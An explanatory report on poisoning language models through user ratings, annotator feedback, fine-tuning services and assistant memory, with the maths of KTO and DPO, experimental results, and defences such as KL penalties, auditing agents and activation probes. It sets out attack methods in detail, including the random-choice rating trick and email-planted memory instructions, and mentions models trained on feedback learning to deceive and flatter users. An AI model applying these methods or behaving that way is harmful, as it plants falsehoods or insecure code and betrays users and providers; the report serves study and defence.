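Ratings suit an attacker better in one respect. Providers use them late in training, so there may be less further training to undo the effect. Because these differences have opposite effects, only experiments on ratings can show how much dilution protects a chatbot. The next section covers those experiments.

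### Attackers who return at every update

Someone who rates answers can also come back after each update. Wang and Chaudhuri's *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (2018) began the systematic study of attacks on models that learn from a stream of data. *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) explains that the attacker has to predict both future data and how the model will change, including in response to the attack.

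An attacker's uncertainty about the data may not protect the learner much. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) proved an upper limit on how much an attacker loses by not knowing where the data comes from. In its experiments, attackers who could not see future data still came close to the best possible result. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) showed that, under realistic assumptions, an attacker's success against common defences depends on how easy the learning problem is.

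Hu and Duan (2026) study what a learner can guarantee over many updates in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. In their model, the learner trains on one batch of data per round and then loses access to it. Its basic defence is regularisation, here a penalty for moving the weights far from their values in the previous round. The attacker can poison only a limited number of rounds and change the data by only a limited amount each time.

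An attack is frequent if it poisons a fixed proportion of rounds, and infrequent if the number of poisoned rounds stays the same however long training continues. It is unbounded if the budget for each attack grows at least in proportion to the total number of rounds. It is shifted if the attacker's changes lean in one direction, and non-shifted if they average to zero. The table shows when Hu and Duan can guarantee that the model's error eventually shrinks to zero.

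| How often | Size of each attack | Direction | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | None |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | None |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, with an added check on updates |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, and faster with a specially chosen penalty |

Their proof for frequent, shifted attacks uses a model with a single weight. In each round, the learner observes the correct value plus some noise. Its new estimate is *c* times the old estimate plus (1 − *c*) times the observation, where a stronger penalty means a *c* closer to 1. The attacker adds the same amount, Δ, to every observation. If *m* is the average error, then after each round

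*m*(new) − Δ = *c* × (*m*(old) − Δ).

The difference between the error and Δ therefore shrinks by the factor *c* each time, and the error approaches Δ.

If *c* is 0.9 and the learner starts with no error, the error reaches 65% of Δ after 10 rounds and more than 99% after 50. With a stronger penalty, where *c* is 0.99, it reaches only about 39% after 50 rounds. But the stronger penalty slows honest corrections just as much, so a model that started with a mistake would still have about 60% of it after 50 honest rounds. Strengthening the penalty over time could stop the drift, but it would also make part of the original mistake permanent. If the attacker reaches only one round in ten, the error is smaller but still settles around a tenth of Δ rather than at zero.

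Hu and Duan add a check for infrequent attacks that compares consecutive updates. If they look abnormal, the system discards the last two and restores the version before them. The error the attack still causes is at most proportional to *K*²/*T*, where *K* is the number of poisoned rounds and *T* the total, so doubling the number of poisoned rounds can quadruple this error. The proof covers linear models and an attacker who changes only the labels. In tests on two image-recognition datasets, with 10 of 100 rounds poisoned, the check caught every attack, even on one dataset where accuracy stayed too stable to reveal them.

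A thumbs up has a fixed size, so a dishonest rater can't mount one enormous attack, but they can push the model slightly in the same direction at every update. Regularisation isn't guaranteed to stop this kind of frequent, bounded, shifted attack, though the attack may still fail. The theory assumes an attacker who knows the model's weights and can alter a whole round of data, and chatbot users can do neither. It also leaves out providers' defences, such as trusted test data and records of which account sent each rating.

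For ratings, Δ corresponds to how far the attackers shift average approval on a subject. On a popular subject the shift would be tiny, but in the medicine example it is 67.5 percentage points. If only 100 honest users rate the claim in each cycle, 300 false approvals per cycle would be enough to keep the shift that large.

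## Can user ratings plant false facts or unsafe habits in a language model?

In laboratory tests, researchers have used ratings to train a small chatbot to write insecure code and to make it more likely to pick a false statement over a true one. Getting it to state the falsehood in its own words was much harder. No experiment has yet tested this on a commercial product, so the evidence comes from simulations and from how the training methods work.

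### From a thumbs up to a change in the weights

For any prompt *x*, a language model gives every possible response *y* a probability. Let π(*y*|*x*) be that probability in the model being trained, and π₀(*y*|*x*) the probability in its fixed reference copy. Preference tuning compares the two:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)]

Before training, the two copies are identical, so *r* is zero. If training makes the response more likely, *r* becomes positive, and if less likely, negative.

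Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that learns from single ratings. The initials stand for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who showed that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. In the version that Hilel and colleagues used for their attack experiments,

KTO loss = average of 1 − σ(*f* β [*r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*(*x*)])

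The average covers all the logged interactions. The rating *f* is 1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down. The logistic function, σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The reference point *z*(*x*) is the average of *r* over the responses the current model would give to the prompt *x*. The provider chooses the positive number β, and a larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to its reference copy. *MR-Align* (2025) gives a more general form with an extra weight, λ, which lets approved and rejected responses count differently.

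For example, take β = 1 and ignore *z*. The loss for any response starts at 1/2. Doubling the response's probability lowers the loss to 1/3 if the user rated it thumbs up and raises it to 2/3 if the user rated it thumbs down. Training therefore makes responses rated thumbs up more likely and those rated thumbs down less likely, regardless of whether they are true.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, had earlier proposed a method that learns from pairs. If *y*⁺ is the response a person preferred and *y*⁻ the one they rejected, then

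DPO loss = average of −log σ(β [*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)])

The average is over all the pairs, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. A pair has more influence on the weights while the model ranks its two responses in the wrong order, and less as the model learns the preference.

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, although KTO learns only whether each response was good or bad. They point out that companies can collect such ratings faster and more cheaply than comparisons between responses. This makes thumbs-up ratings attractive to providers as training data and to attackers as a way to influence the model.

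### Earlier attacks by annotators

In the first studies of poisoned preferences, the attacker had more access than a chatbot user has. Many providers pay annotators to compare responses, and a dishonest one can submit false comparisons. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr used poisoned feedback to plant a trigger that makes the model give answers it would normally refuse to give.

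Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHFPoison*, studied an annotator who reverses selected rankings so that the model learns to write longer answers, which take more computing power. The attack lengthened answers without weakening the model's safety training. In another test, they planted a backdoor that lengthened answers to questions containing a trigger word. The attacker doesn't have to write any responses, but must help rank the provider's data.

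*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) assumed an attacker who could insert whole poisoned comparisons into the dataset. Hilel and colleagues group it with other studies of attacks that require privileged access to the training data, because the attacker controls both the prompts and the responses attributed to the model.

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) also let the attacker edit the data, and compared 22 models trained with DPO. In one attack, they altered 3% of a preference dataset by rewriting the preferred responses to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration and adding a trigger sentence to the prompts. They measured how much more often each model mentioned the subject when the trigger was present, compared with a model trained on clean data.

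The attack's effect varied widely by model and subject. Averaged over the four subjects, the increase was less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B but 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14B. Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 86 points more often, but Tesla only 6 points more often. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The increase was smaller in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version, but larger in the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 than in its 7-billion-weight version.

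In their second attack, Fu and colleagues altered 5% of another dataset by swapping the preferred and rejected responses and adding a trigger to the prompts. This reduced qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness when the trigger was present. Chatbot users can't edit a provider's files in either way, so these studies don't show what someone could achieve with only prompts and ratings.

### Why an undecided model is easier to steer

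The user can't directly control what the model writes, so Hilel and colleagues have the user ask it to choose at random between a false statement and a harmless one. The user then gives a thumbs up if the false statement appears, or a thumbs down if the harmless one does. The model still writes the response, as the system requires, but the user has supplied both options.

A simple case shows why the random choice helps. Suppose the prompt can produce only these two responses, and the false one appears with probability *p*. The user can reward it only when it appears. At the start of KTO training, each reward raises the log-odds of the false response, log [*p*/(1 − *p*)], by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*. The average effect per attempt is therefore proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when the two responses are equally likely.

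The average effect of each attempt to reward the harmful statement is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model produces that statement. This product is highest when *p* is 0.5, where it equals 0.25. If *p* is 0.01 or 0.99, it is only 0.0099, so the attacker needs about 25 times as many attempts for the same effect. A single thumbs up raises the log-odds of a very unlikely response more than those of an evenly balanced one, but the attacker rarely gets the chance to give it. If the response is already almost certain, the attacker can reward it often, but each reward changes little. Giving a thumbs down to the harmless statement has the same average effect, because that statement appears in a share 1 − *p* of attempts and each rating has an effect proportional to *p*.

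With DPO, the attack also works better when the model is undecided, for a slightly different reason. Every pair has the same weight in the formula at the start of training, but the attacker needs two different responses to choose between. If the model has two possible responses and gives one with probability *p*, two independent responses differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% when both are equally likely, and about 2% when one has a 99% chance.

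*Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a related result for a different training method, which rewards a model for its answers. If the rewards for the model's answers to a prompt hardly vary, the average update for that prompt is close to zero. A model that always gives the same answer to a prompt, and always gets the same rating for it, therefore learns little from that prompt.

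However, the attacker has to use an unusual prompt that the model might answer in different ways, while another user will ask an ordinary question. The attack works only if what the model learns from the attacker's prompt also changes its answer to the ordinary question. Hilel and colleagues therefore also tried adding the ordinary question to the end of the attack prompt.

The researchers separately tested whether models would make the random choice. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of trials, and a Qwen model with 7 billion weights did so in about 47%. Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chatbot of the same size, included it in 68% of its responses, sometimes with extra text. The first step therefore works on a commercial model, but the researchers couldn't retrain GPT-5 on the resulting ratings.

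### What the ratings changed

In their training experiments, Hilel and colleagues trained only an adapter for Zephyr. A typical dataset had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The rest came from a public collection of rated responses and represented honest users.

The main test gave the model a choice between a false statement and a harmless one. The attack success rate was the share of questions on which the model gave the false statement a higher probability. The invented facts were about animals that the researchers had made up. The false news included a sudden 9% fall in the US stock market. The insecure code connected to a website without checking its security certificate, which could let someone intercept the data.

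The table gives the results from the paper's two versions. All rows use KTO unless they mention DPO.

| What the attack tried to plant | Test | Poisoned examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, with the attacker writing the responses | Two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 97% |
| Invented facts, using ratings | Two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 51%, up from 5% |
| The same, with the ordinary question added | Two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 65%, up from 5% |
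| False news | Two choices | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%, up from 34% |
| Insecure code | Two choices | 200 of 2,000 in the revised version | 53%, up from 0–3% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 60% |
| Invented facts and false news | Open-ended | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Little or none |
| False facts, in a preliminary test | Open-ended | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% |
| Invented facts, with DPO | Two choices | 200 of 2,000 | About 11% |
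| Invented facts, with DPO | Open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | 5% |

An attacker who could write the responses had a large advantage over one who could only rate them. Even so, the rise from 5% to 51% shows that ratings on an artificial prompt can affect answers to a different prompt. The ratings mostly removed the model's tendency to reject the claim about the invented animal. The result doesn't show that the model came to believe the claim, because a model with no preference between the two statements would also choose the false one about half the time. Adding the ordinary question had a clearer effect, since 65% is above chance.

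The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at about 60%, so a provider that checked only such scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The insecure code results are the most worrying because the model wrote the flaw in 60% of its answers to ordinary programming requests. Hilel and colleagues suggest that the flaw was easier to teach than the invented animal because the model could already write the code both ways, so the ratings only had to shift it toward the insecure one. The invented animal contradicted what the model had learned about the world, so the ratings first had to counteract that learning.

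### How much clean data helps

Hilel and colleagues also tried to plant false news by training models on different mixtures of poisoned and clean examples. In the revised paper, they report a success rate of about 73% with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, as earlier work on other kinds of training data had suggested.

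The figure of 100 is uncertain because the first version of the paper reported the same 73%, also with 10,000 clean examples, for 1,000 poisoned ones. Similarly, for the insecure code result, the first version gives 53% with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, whereas the revision gives 53% with 200 out of 2,000. New experiments may have produced the same numbers, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. The evidence that a few hundred poisoned ratings can have an effect is stronger than the evidence that exactly 100 can.

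The clean examples were also unlikely to correct the false claims. They came from a dataset Zephyr had already trained on, and the researchers expected them to change its behaviour very little. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated ratings give little protection, but it doesn't test how well a similar number of honest ratings on the same subject would work.

### Choosing a false claim and repeating it

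People usually ask chatbots open questions rather than giving them two statements to choose from, so Hilel and colleagues tested the models on open questions and had another model, GPT-4o, judge the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to contain at least part of the planted claim; a more negative tone alone was not enough.

The attack largely failed to plant false facts when 10% to 40% of the examples in datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 were poisoned. The model went back to what it had learned before the attack. The researchers reached a 16% success rate only when they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples. They describe that experiment as preliminary, and Hilel and colleagues give lower figures on their conference poster, with 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news.

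They argue that even more poisoned data could eventually close the gap. That may be true, but attackers who have to supply half the training data are no longer a small minority of users.

The two kinds of test also used differently trained models. For the open-ended tests, the researchers made smaller adjustments to the weights and went through the data three times instead of once, because the model might otherwise have collapsed. The results therefore don't show how the models that chose the false statement most often would have answered an open question.

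The DPO results were weaker still. In the two-choice test, Hilel and colleagues report 11%, which could be either the final success rate or the increase from the starting rate of about 5%. Either way, it is far below the 51% and 65% they reached with KTO. In open-ended answers, the model repeated the claim only 5% of the time. These results don't support their description of DPO as comparable to KTO.

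Models trained with DPO can be poisoned. Fu and colleagues used DPO in the experiments where poisoning raised the rate at which some models mentioned the planted subject by more than 80 points. Their attacker could rewrite the responses, and the trigger was present during the test. A chatbot user has much less control through ratings, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show how much this explains the gap between their results.

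### Could one user do this?

Hilel and colleagues claim in their revised abstract that "a single unprivileged user can induce persistent, system-wide changes" to a model's behaviour. One person could submit 200 ratings. If the provider trained a shared model on them, any effect would reach everyone who used that model.

But the experiments contained no users or accounts. A script assembled the training examples and assigned the ratings. In the main tests, 10% of the data was poisoned, far more than one person could normally contribute to a popular chatbot. The result with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 is closer to a single-user attack, but the descriptions of that result conflict. Many providers could have far more than 10,000 ratings, and none of these experiments used that many.

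A provider might also train on only a sample of its ratings, remove near-identical prompts, or limit how much each account's ratings count. Each of these steps could stop one person more easily than a group using hundreds of accounts. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

The change was persistent in that it lasted after the attack prompt was gone, unlike the effect of a jailbreak. But the researchers did not test whether it would survive later updates with new, honest ratings. Their results support the narrower claim that a few hundred ratings, few enough for one person to submit, can change a small model's behaviour if the provider trains on them without effective filtering.

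### Has anyone done it to a commercial model?

No confirmed attack of this kind on a commercial language model appears to be public. In the closest case that Banerjee and Aarne describe, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. According to Banerjee and Aarne, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, which let users get past the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. If it is accurate, one outsider influenced a commercial model's training, but he could write the training text himself, which users who only rate responses cannot do.

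The lack of reports is weak evidence that ratings haven't caused a large and obvious change in a popular chatbot, since millions of people would have had a chance to notice it. It is much weaker evidence that ratings haven't planted a false claim on an obscure subject or slightly increased how often a model writes insecure code. Users see the answers but not the ratings behind them, so they could easily mistake a planted claim for an ordinary error.

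People may have tried this without the public learning of it. The provider holds the records that could reveal an attempt, but it may not have examined them or may prefer not to publish what it found. The public learned about the repeated attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter because someone who had worked on Google's defences described them. A failed attempt on a chatbot would leave even less for outsiders to find.

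A harmful change after training on feedback doesn't prove that someone attacked the model, as Cursor's experience with Composer showed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models to earn approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive those users. OpenAI also partly blamed user feedback for an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

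A provider could get better evidence by attacking a private copy of its own system. Testers would use ordinary accounts to rate claims about an invented animal, and the provider would filter their ratings as usual and mix them with real feedback. It could then ask the updated model open questions about the animal to find out how many ratings, from how many accounts, it takes to change the answers.

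## What can a customer do with a fine-tuning service?

A customer of a fine-tuning service writes both the prompts and the answers that the model learns from. This gives them far more control than a chatbot user who can only rate the model's answers. Researchers acting as customers have trained models to stop refusing harmful requests, and to give harmful answers on subjects the training examples never mentioned. The customer changes only their own copy of the model, so the people at risk are those the customer uses it against and those who use a product built on it.

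### From upload to private copy

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual procedure. The customer uploads a file of at least 10 examples, each with a prompt and the desired answer, then chooses a base model and starts a training job, which takes minutes or hours. When the job finishes, the customer receives an ID for the new model and sends requests to that ID. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists ordinary reasons for fine-tuning, such as getting answers in a consistent format or making a small, cheap model good at one task.

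Providers add safety checks. Microsoft scans the training file and stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. After training, it tests the new model for harmful responses before the customer can use it. The model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can also monitor requests to the model.

Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains an adapter instead of changing all the model's weights. Each layer of a language model stores its weights in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, *W*, unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner ones, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain only 128,000, or 0.8% as many. Training is cheap because it adjusts only *B* and *A*, and other customers continue to use the original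 *W*. However, a small adapter can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

### Who can be harmed

A customer who trains away a model's refusals can use the copy against outsiders, for instance to write phishing emails or malicious software.

A customer could fine-tune a model to recommend a worthless supplement and offer it as a health chatbot. Users can't inspect the training file, and they may trust the chatbot more because the customer advertises the well-known model behind it. They can learn little about the fine-tuned copy from the provider's tests of the original model.

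The customer can be a victim too. A contractor who prepares the training file could add harmful examples without the company's knowledge.

### Why narrow training can have broad effects

A customer can weaken a model's safeguards, even without meaning to. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, compromised its safeguards. Fine-tuning on common datasets with nothing harmful in them also weakened the safeguards to some extent. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, so the price and the number of examples may not apply to newer ones.

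The model became more willing to answer requests about malware and bomb-making, although the ten examples did not cover them. Stanford HAI took this as a sign that fine-tuning had removed safeguards and exposed behaviour the model was already capable of. Providers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of its training, which suppresses harmful abilities without erasing them. Fine-tuning then rewards the model only for matching the customer's answers, so it does nothing to preserve the habit of refusing unless those answers include refusals.

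Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its training examples contained only code.

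Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. They used four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful advice on law, medicine and security. For each subject, they trained an adapter on 5,400 of these examples and a comparison model on harmless answers.

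They then asked every model eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training subject, each in three formats. Another AI model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well-intentioned they were) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence. Before any fine-tuning, 0.08% of answers were misaligned.

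| Training subject | Misaligned answers after harmless training | Misaligned answers after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.34% | 4.01% |
| Law | 0.33% | 25.29% |
| Medicine | 0.00% | 19.75% |
| Security | 0.12% | 26.25% |

Fine-tuning might make a model forget its safety training, whatever the examples contain. This could explain part of the increase in the code experiment, where harmless examples also had an effect, but it can't explain the results in law, medicine and security, where the rate stayed close to zero in comparison models trained on harmless examples.

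Kaczér and colleagues describe research that offers another explanation. A model can fit harmful examples by learning to behave badly either on one subject or in general, and the second takes a smaller change to its weights. Other researchers have found directions in a model's internal calculations that correspond to an "evil" persona. If training pushes the model along such a direction, its answers on every subject can change.

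The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern, because each comes from a single training run and the researchers found that scores could shift with a different AI judge. The harmful training also made 11% to 23% of the general answers incoherent, which a customer would probably notice.

### Screening the training file

A provider can first try to stop a harmful fine-tuning job by screening the training examples. Screening is quick and happens before anyone can use the new model, but it sometimes blocks legitimate work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that the service had rejected a training file as unsafe even though OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of its entries. The customer's account is the only evidence that the file was harmless.

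*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, by Davies, Winsor and colleagues, shows that screening examples one at a time is also limited as a defence against fine-tuning attacks.

### Limits during training

The provider runs the training, so it can change the procedure in ways the customer can't switch off. Kaczér and colleagues compared several such changes by how well they prevented emergent misalignment and how much they hindered customers' legitimate tasks.

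One method penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour:

loss = error on the customer's examples + λ × difference from the original model's predictions

The difference is the KL divergence, a standard measure, and the provider chooses λ. As with regularisation, a larger λ limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

Another method uses a persona vector, a list of numbers that represents "evil" in the model's internal calculations. The provider adds this vector to those calculations during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already pushes the model toward the bad trait, the weights don't have to shift toward it to fit harmful examples. Inoculation prompting works on similar reasoning, but the provider instead adds a written instruction to behave badly to the training prompts and leaves it out later.

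The method that Kaczér and colleagues favour mixes ordinary, well-behaved examples into the customer's data. To choose them, the provider compares how improbable each example's answer is to a misaligned model and to the original one. The score is roughly

(misaligned model's loss − original model's loss) / original model's loss

If the losses are 1.8 and 1.2, the score is 0.5. A high score means a misaligned model would be unlikely to give that answer, so training on it counteracts the misalignment. The researchers also dropped answers that looked like refusals, because too many of them made the models less coherent. The added examples amounted to 5% of the customer's data.

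The table compares these methods with training without an added defence. The last three columns show accuracy on legitimate tasks: arithmetic with redefined symbols, questions in Faroese, and school mathematics learned from rewards instead of sample answers.

| Method | Misaligned general answers, across the four subjects | Misaligned medical answers after harmful medical training | Redefined arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics |
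|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 4.0–26.3% | 51.7% | 30–38% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 0.4–2.2% | 35.8% | 0–1% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Persona vector | 0.1–1.8% | 29.7% | 32–39% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.9–17.9% | 52.5% | 34–38% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Selected safe examples | 0.3–1.5% | 52.4% | 33–38% | 40.3% | Not tested |

The KL penalty prevented the model from learning the redefined arithmetic, so a customer with an unusual task might pay for training that achieves nothing. The penalty did not prevent learning in Faroese, a more realistic task. The persona vector was harmless in the first two tasks but badly damaged performance in mathematics, where accuracy had been 66.3% before any training. Mixing in selected safe examples had little effect on the tasks where the researchers tested this method. In mathematics they tried only randomly chosen safe examples,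 which also did no harm.

The selected examples reduced emergent misalignment by 94% on average, but the model still gave harmful answers to about half of the medical questions. Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage because they wanted to stop misalignment from spreading without preventing the model from learning the customer's task. But someone using a health chatbot built on that model could still get harmful medical advice, which is the main danger, so the method protects well-meaning customers from side effects better than it protects the public from a malicious customer.

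Even the reduction in general misalignment may be smaller than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* reports that common remedies, such as inoculation prompting or later training on harmless data, can leave models that pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a question contains cues from the original training. For example, a model trained on insecure code might answer everyday questions well but misbehave when one resembles a coding task. Kaczér and colleagues relied mainly on general questions, so the low misalignment rates they found don't rule this out.

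### Auditing the finished copy

After training, the provider can examine the customer's data and the new model together. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, that does this. The agent can read the training examples, question the model from before and after fine-tuning, run safety tests and write code. At the end of each audit, it rates the risk of the fine-tuning job from 0 to 10.

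The researchers ran more than 1,400 audits on models produced by eight kinds of attack and five harmless training jobs. The attacks included backdoors, emergent misalignment, encoded text and a small amount of harmful data in a large, otherwise harmless file. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the malicious jobs while wrongly flagging 1% of its audits of harmless ones.

The agent detected every type of attack in at least one audit. It did worst on subliminal learning, the hidden transfer of a trait from one model to another. The training file in that case held only sequences of numbers, so the agent had little to investigate.

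The agent needed access to both the training data and the model. At the same false-positive rate, it detected 23.1% of malicious jobs from the training data alone and 19.4% from a standard safety test alone. Reading the data helped it work out which questions might reveal a hidden behaviour, and it could then ask the model those questions.

The main result comes from 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of harmless ones, so the agent's 1% false-alarm rate represents a single false alarm, made at a threshold of 9 out of 10. Raising the threshold enough to avoid it would have cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. A larger test could therefore give a noticeably different figure.

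Even if the agent wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless jobs, that would be a problem for a large service. Suppose 100 of 100,000 jobs are malicious. The agent would catch about 56 and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless jobs, so roughly 95% of its alarms would be false. The real proportion of malicious jobs is unknown. The five harmless jobs were also deliberately difficult, and some suspicion was reasonable. For instance, a model trained on Kashmiri text had sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests.

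An agent that reviewed ten separate audits of the same job detected 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. Ten audits would still be affordable, since each cost about $1 and the average training job cost $120. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expect a skilled attacker might succeed. A customer whose first job fails can also try again with a new account unless the provider checks identities.

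Automated tests of finished models have wrongly blocked customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a retrained model failed the tests, although an earlier copy made with the same data and settings had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had since released an update to prevent this.

### Monitoring the copy in use

If a harmful copy passes the audit, the provider can still try to stop individual requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* lists safety classifiers, cybersecurity checks and monitoring for misalignment among the company's safeguards for its models.

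Most monitors check a model's input and output text, but a provider can also examine the model's internal calculations. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the request is harmful.

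*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested whether a probe trained on a model's internal activations can detect harmful requests written in cipher. This may work because a model has to represent the meaning of an encoded request internally to answer it. The paper's benchmark, CIFR, covers both customers who train a model to answer harmful requests in cipher and customers with legitimate purposes. The researchers trained one probe on activations from several fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 70B, then tested it on seven ciphers, including three it had not seen in training.

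The probe averaged more than 99% accuracy on these ciphers, and its lowest result was 96.8%. A separate advanced model that read the text scored 45.8% on its worst cipher, and a fine-tuned model asked to check its own input scored 87.4%. The probe was also at least 99.6% accurate on copies trained for legitimate purposes, although the researchers describe its false-positive rates as low to moderate.

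These figures are much higher than the audit's 56.2%, but the probe had an easier task. It classified individual requests and was trained on examples of the one family of attack it had to detect. The auditing agent had to judge whole training jobs and was not told what kind of attack to expect. When trained only on plain text, the probe was poor at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar ciphers, so it might also miss an entirely new method. The researchers did not test it against attackers who knew about the probe and trained their copy of the model to evade it.

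### OpenAI's withdrawal and the services that remain

OpenAI launched its current fine-tuning service in August 2023. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). The company is now closing the service to customers in three steps, described in OpenAI's *Deprecations*.

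On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform. On 2 July, it also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. For many customers, that will be on 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 along with their fine-tuned versions.

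OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). The company wrote that newer models are much better at following instructions and formats, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning.

Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Sawers reported in May 2026 that business customers could fine-tune Google's Gemini models through its Vertex AI platform and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft also offers fine-tuning through its Foundry platform to customers with an Azure subscription, which is free to open.

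People can also download a model with publicly available weights and fine-tune it on their own computers. No provider can then screen the data, audit the copy or monitor its use. The defences described here therefore matter most for models available only through a provider, especially if they are more capable than the ones anyone can download.

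## Can lasting instructions be planted in an assistant's memory?

In experiments, researchers have planted false preferences and instructions in an assistant's persistent memory by sending its user an email or a calendar invitation. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so the attacker doesn't need a fine-tuning service or have to wait for the provider's next update. It usually affects only one account, but some systems share a memory among many users, and in those one user can change the answers another receives.

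### From a saved note to a later answer

An assistant with memory writes something down, stores it, retrieves it in a later conversation and uses it in an answer. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an assistant can come to write to memory. It may follow an explicit request to remember something. It may have standing instructions to save whatever it judges relevant. It may run out of space in a long conversation and save a summary. Some agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email) also turn a completed task into a procedure they can reuse.

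Some systems store the original text, while others extract short facts, write summaries or link related notes. Rewriting sometimes destroys a planted instruction, but it can also hide where the instruction came from. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email falsely claiming that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. If the assistant saves this as a preference and leaves out the sender, the entry looks like something the user said. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) is about this loss of origin.

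When the user makes a request, most systems search the memory store for similar entries and add the best matches to the text the model reads. Bhowmik (2026) points out in *The Price of Safety* that this search ranks entries by similarity and never checks whether they are trustworthy. Other systems load the saved memory at the start of every session, so a planted entry doesn't have to resemble the request to reach the model.

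In the last step, the model reads the retrieved entries along with the user's request. As in other prompt injections, it may then treat a stranger's instruction as the user's own.

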